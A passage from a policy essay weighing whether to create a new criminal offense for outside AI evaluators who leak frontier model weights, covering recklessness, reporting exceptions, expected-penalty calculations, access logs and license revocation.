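A new offense could make some cases easier to prove. The federal law on statistical data is a good model because it punishes an outside researcher who willfully discloses data knowing that the disclosure is prohibited. Under a similar law for evaluators, prosecutors would not have to show that the weights were a trade secret or that the evaluator wanted someone to profit. That would help a lot in prosecuting an evaluator who posted the weights on principle, who might escape conviction under current law. It would make little difference in prosecuting a seller, because both points are already easy to prove when someone sells frontier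 weights.

A new law could also cover recklessness. Leaked weights do the same harm whether the evaluator sold them or ignored warnings about an open server, and deterrence is well suited to people who can prevent a leak by following simple rules. But if an evaluator finds an open server and reports it quickly, the developer may be able to close it before anyone downloads the weights. Some evaluators would say nothing if reporting could send them to prison. METR disclosed its own near misses voluntarily, and other evaluators might be less candid if prosecutors could use such disclosures against them. A recklessness offense would therefore need to spare people who report promptly.

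Supporters can also argue that a statute gives a clear warning. Schipani and Seyhun suggested that insider trading penalties deter poorly when people are unsure what the law forbids. Evaluators handle weights, test results, internal messages and security plans, and it is not always obvious which of these are trade secrets and which are ordinary business information. A statute could clarify this, but so could a two-page summary of the contract and some training. Even a clear warning does not always deter, since Littlejohn leaked tax data despite regular training on the penalties for doing so.

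The best argument for a new penalty may be that it would make developers more willing to give evaluators access. The penalty for leaking statistical data already serves a similar purpose by reassuring the people who supply the data. Developers do worry about secrecy. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI, citing trade secrets, had sought significant control over what evaluators publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

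Better access for evaluators would help considerably. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late, because the most severe risks may arise while a company is still developing the model or using it internally. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from more access, but its point is sound. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose long before the final version of the model, so an evaluator who saw only that version could not have caught it.

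Recent events suggest that evaluators' access does not depend on a new penalty. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees. Six developers have promised to hire auditors without such a penalty. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to grant access whether or not they trusted the evaluator. A penalty might still reassure more cautious companies, or reduce arguments over what access is "reasonably necessary", but nobody seems to have tested this. A higher penalty for stealing weights would not persuade a developer that mainly fears embarrassing findings to grant access.

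### Objections to a new offense

A modest penalty for recklessness could matter more than raising the maximum for sellers from ten years to 20, because the maximum prison term for recklessness today is probably zero. Opponents can point out that courts rarely come close to the maximum sentences they already have, as in Ding's case. This is a good objection to a longer maximum for sellers, but it does not apply to a new penalty for recklessness.

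Another objection is that a new penalty would not help anyone catch the thief. A harsher law would not have helped Google notice Ding's copying any sooner. Colleagues who know that selling weights is a crime already have a reason to report suspicious behavior, although a new offense might encourage more of them to do so. Congress could require access logs and audits to help detect theft without creating any offense.

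Evaluators also have reputations to protect. An evaluation firm that leaked one client's weights would probably lose its other clients, so its managers have good reason to be careful even without the threat of prosecution. This argument is convincing for an established firm but weaker for an employee who is about to leave and has only a small share in the firm's future income. It is also weaker for firms that enter the market only because a law creates demand for audits, since they start with little reputation to lose. Reputation deters leaks only if clients find out where a leak came from.

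The most serious objection is that a new penalty could discourage honest reporting. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). They had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the case concerned alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organization (cited in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns.

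The three were employees rather than evaluators, and the facts are in dispute. But if losing a job can make people afraid to talk to outsiders, the risk of prison would presumably frighten them more. A new law could exempt honest reports, but an evaluator would still have to decide in advance whether a report qualified. The FRONTIER Act's duty to warn Commerce applies only to an "imminent catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who thought a model might pose such a risk in six months could not be sure that it counted as imminent.

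A criminal penalty for breaking confidentiality would also let developers help define the crime, because they write the confidentiality terms under the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law. A developer could declare every test result confidential, and the evaluator would have to argue in court that the terms went too far. The majority in *Van Buren* was similarly wary of turning employers' computer policies into criminal law. Congress could avoid this by naming what the offense protects, such as model weights, and leaving everything else to contract law.

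A special offense that covers evaluators but not employees is also hard to justify. METR's researchers now have the same level of access as Anthropic's staff, and a developer usually has far more employees than outside evaluators. A law protecting weights would be fairer, and would deter more people, if it applied to anyone with authorized access.

### Which part of the expected penalty each design changes

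Each way of writing a new law changes a different factor in the expected penalty (chance of detection × chance of conviction × penalty) and best deters a different group of people.

| Design choice | What it changes | Whom it affects most | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the requirement of a profit motive | Raises the chance of conviction | People who leak on principle | May discourage honest reporting |
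| Cover recklessness | Makes conviction possible where it is not now | Careless evaluators | People may hide accidents |
| Raise the maximum sentence | Raises the penalty on paper | The few who would get the maximum | Courts may not use it |
| Set an offense level that ignores the loss amount | Raises the penalty in practice | Thieves caught before anyone uses the weights | The same sentence may suit some cases badly |
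| Require access logs and random audits | Raises the chance of detection | Anyone who might copy the weights | Cost, and monitoring that could expose sources |
| Take away the evaluator's license | Adds a penalty with a lower standard of proof | Evaluation firms | The regulator may need the firm too much |
| Protect honest reports | Removes the penalty for reporting | Evaluators who find a danger | A leaker may claim the protection dishonestly |

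For a rough comparison, suppose a developer has a 30% chance of identifying an evaluator who copied its weights, and a convicted evaluator gets 24 months in prison. Suppose also that under existing law, prosecutors convict 80% of identified evaluators who sold the weights but only 10% of those who published them on principle. Finally, suppose a new offense with no profit requirement would raise both conviction rates to 90%, and better logs would double the chance of identification to 60%.

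| Expected prison time | Seller | Leaker on principle |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 5.8 months | 0.7 months |
| With the new offense | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| With better logs | 11.5 months | 1.4 months |
| With both | 13.0 months | 13.0 months |

For the seller, better logs add eight times as much to the expected penalty as the new offense does. For the person who leaks on principle, the new offense multiplies the expected penalty by nine. These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever sellers are already easy to convict and principled leakers are not. However, the formula doesn't measure how people respond to the expected penalty. Littlejohn, for example, expected his leak to ruin his life and went ahead anyway. A new offense would therefore raise the expected penalty most for people who may be among the least likely to respond to it.

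A developer could improve detection without more surveillance of evaluators by giving each one a copy with a different secret trigger phrase trained into it, so that the developer could trace a leaked copy to its source. It could also keep the weights on its own premises, as both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act's rules for annual auditors allow. An evaluator who can run tests but cannot take the file away would find it hard to commit any of the first three acts. Developers may have less freedom to impose this on an IVO, because the FRONTIER Act requires their protocols for IVOs to be narrowly tailored, and an IVO could argue that a strict ban on copying goes further than necessary.

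If the FBI arrested a thief before anyone used the weights, the recommended range might be zero to six months. A fixed offense level would raise that range, while a higher maximum sentence would not. If copying frontier weights without permission started at level 18 whatever the loss, the recommended range would be 27 to 33 months. The Sentencing Commission could make this change for everyone who steals weights, without Congress having to create a special offense for evaluators.

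Revoking a license is probably the best penalty for carelessness, because it is quicker than a trial and affects the people who decide how much to spend on security. Suppose a firm makes $5 million a year in profit from licensed work, and better security would cut its yearly chance of exposing a client's weights from 5% to 1%. If every exposure cost the firm five years of profit, it could justify spending up to $1 million a year on the improvement (4% of $25 million). But a regulator would be reluctant to revoke a license if only two or three firms had one, since developers would struggle to find another evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would at least make this problem visible to Congress by requiring annual reports on how many IVOs exist and how much work they can handle.

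Revoking a firm's license may also fail to punish the individual responsible, who could move to another firm. A personal ban from handling frontier weights would target that person more directly. It might deter a specialist almost as much as a short prison sentence, though it would have little effect on someone who had already found a buyer.

Any new offense should include a reporting exception, because a penalty deters leaks best when honest evaluators have nothing to fear from it. The exception could protect confidential reports to named government bodies about serious danger, even if the developer has broken no law and the danger is not imminent. It should cover individual staff as well as their organizations. It could also protect publishing a finding if the government has not responded within, say, 60 days. It should never protect publishing the weights, because nobody needs to publish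 them to warn the public about a model.
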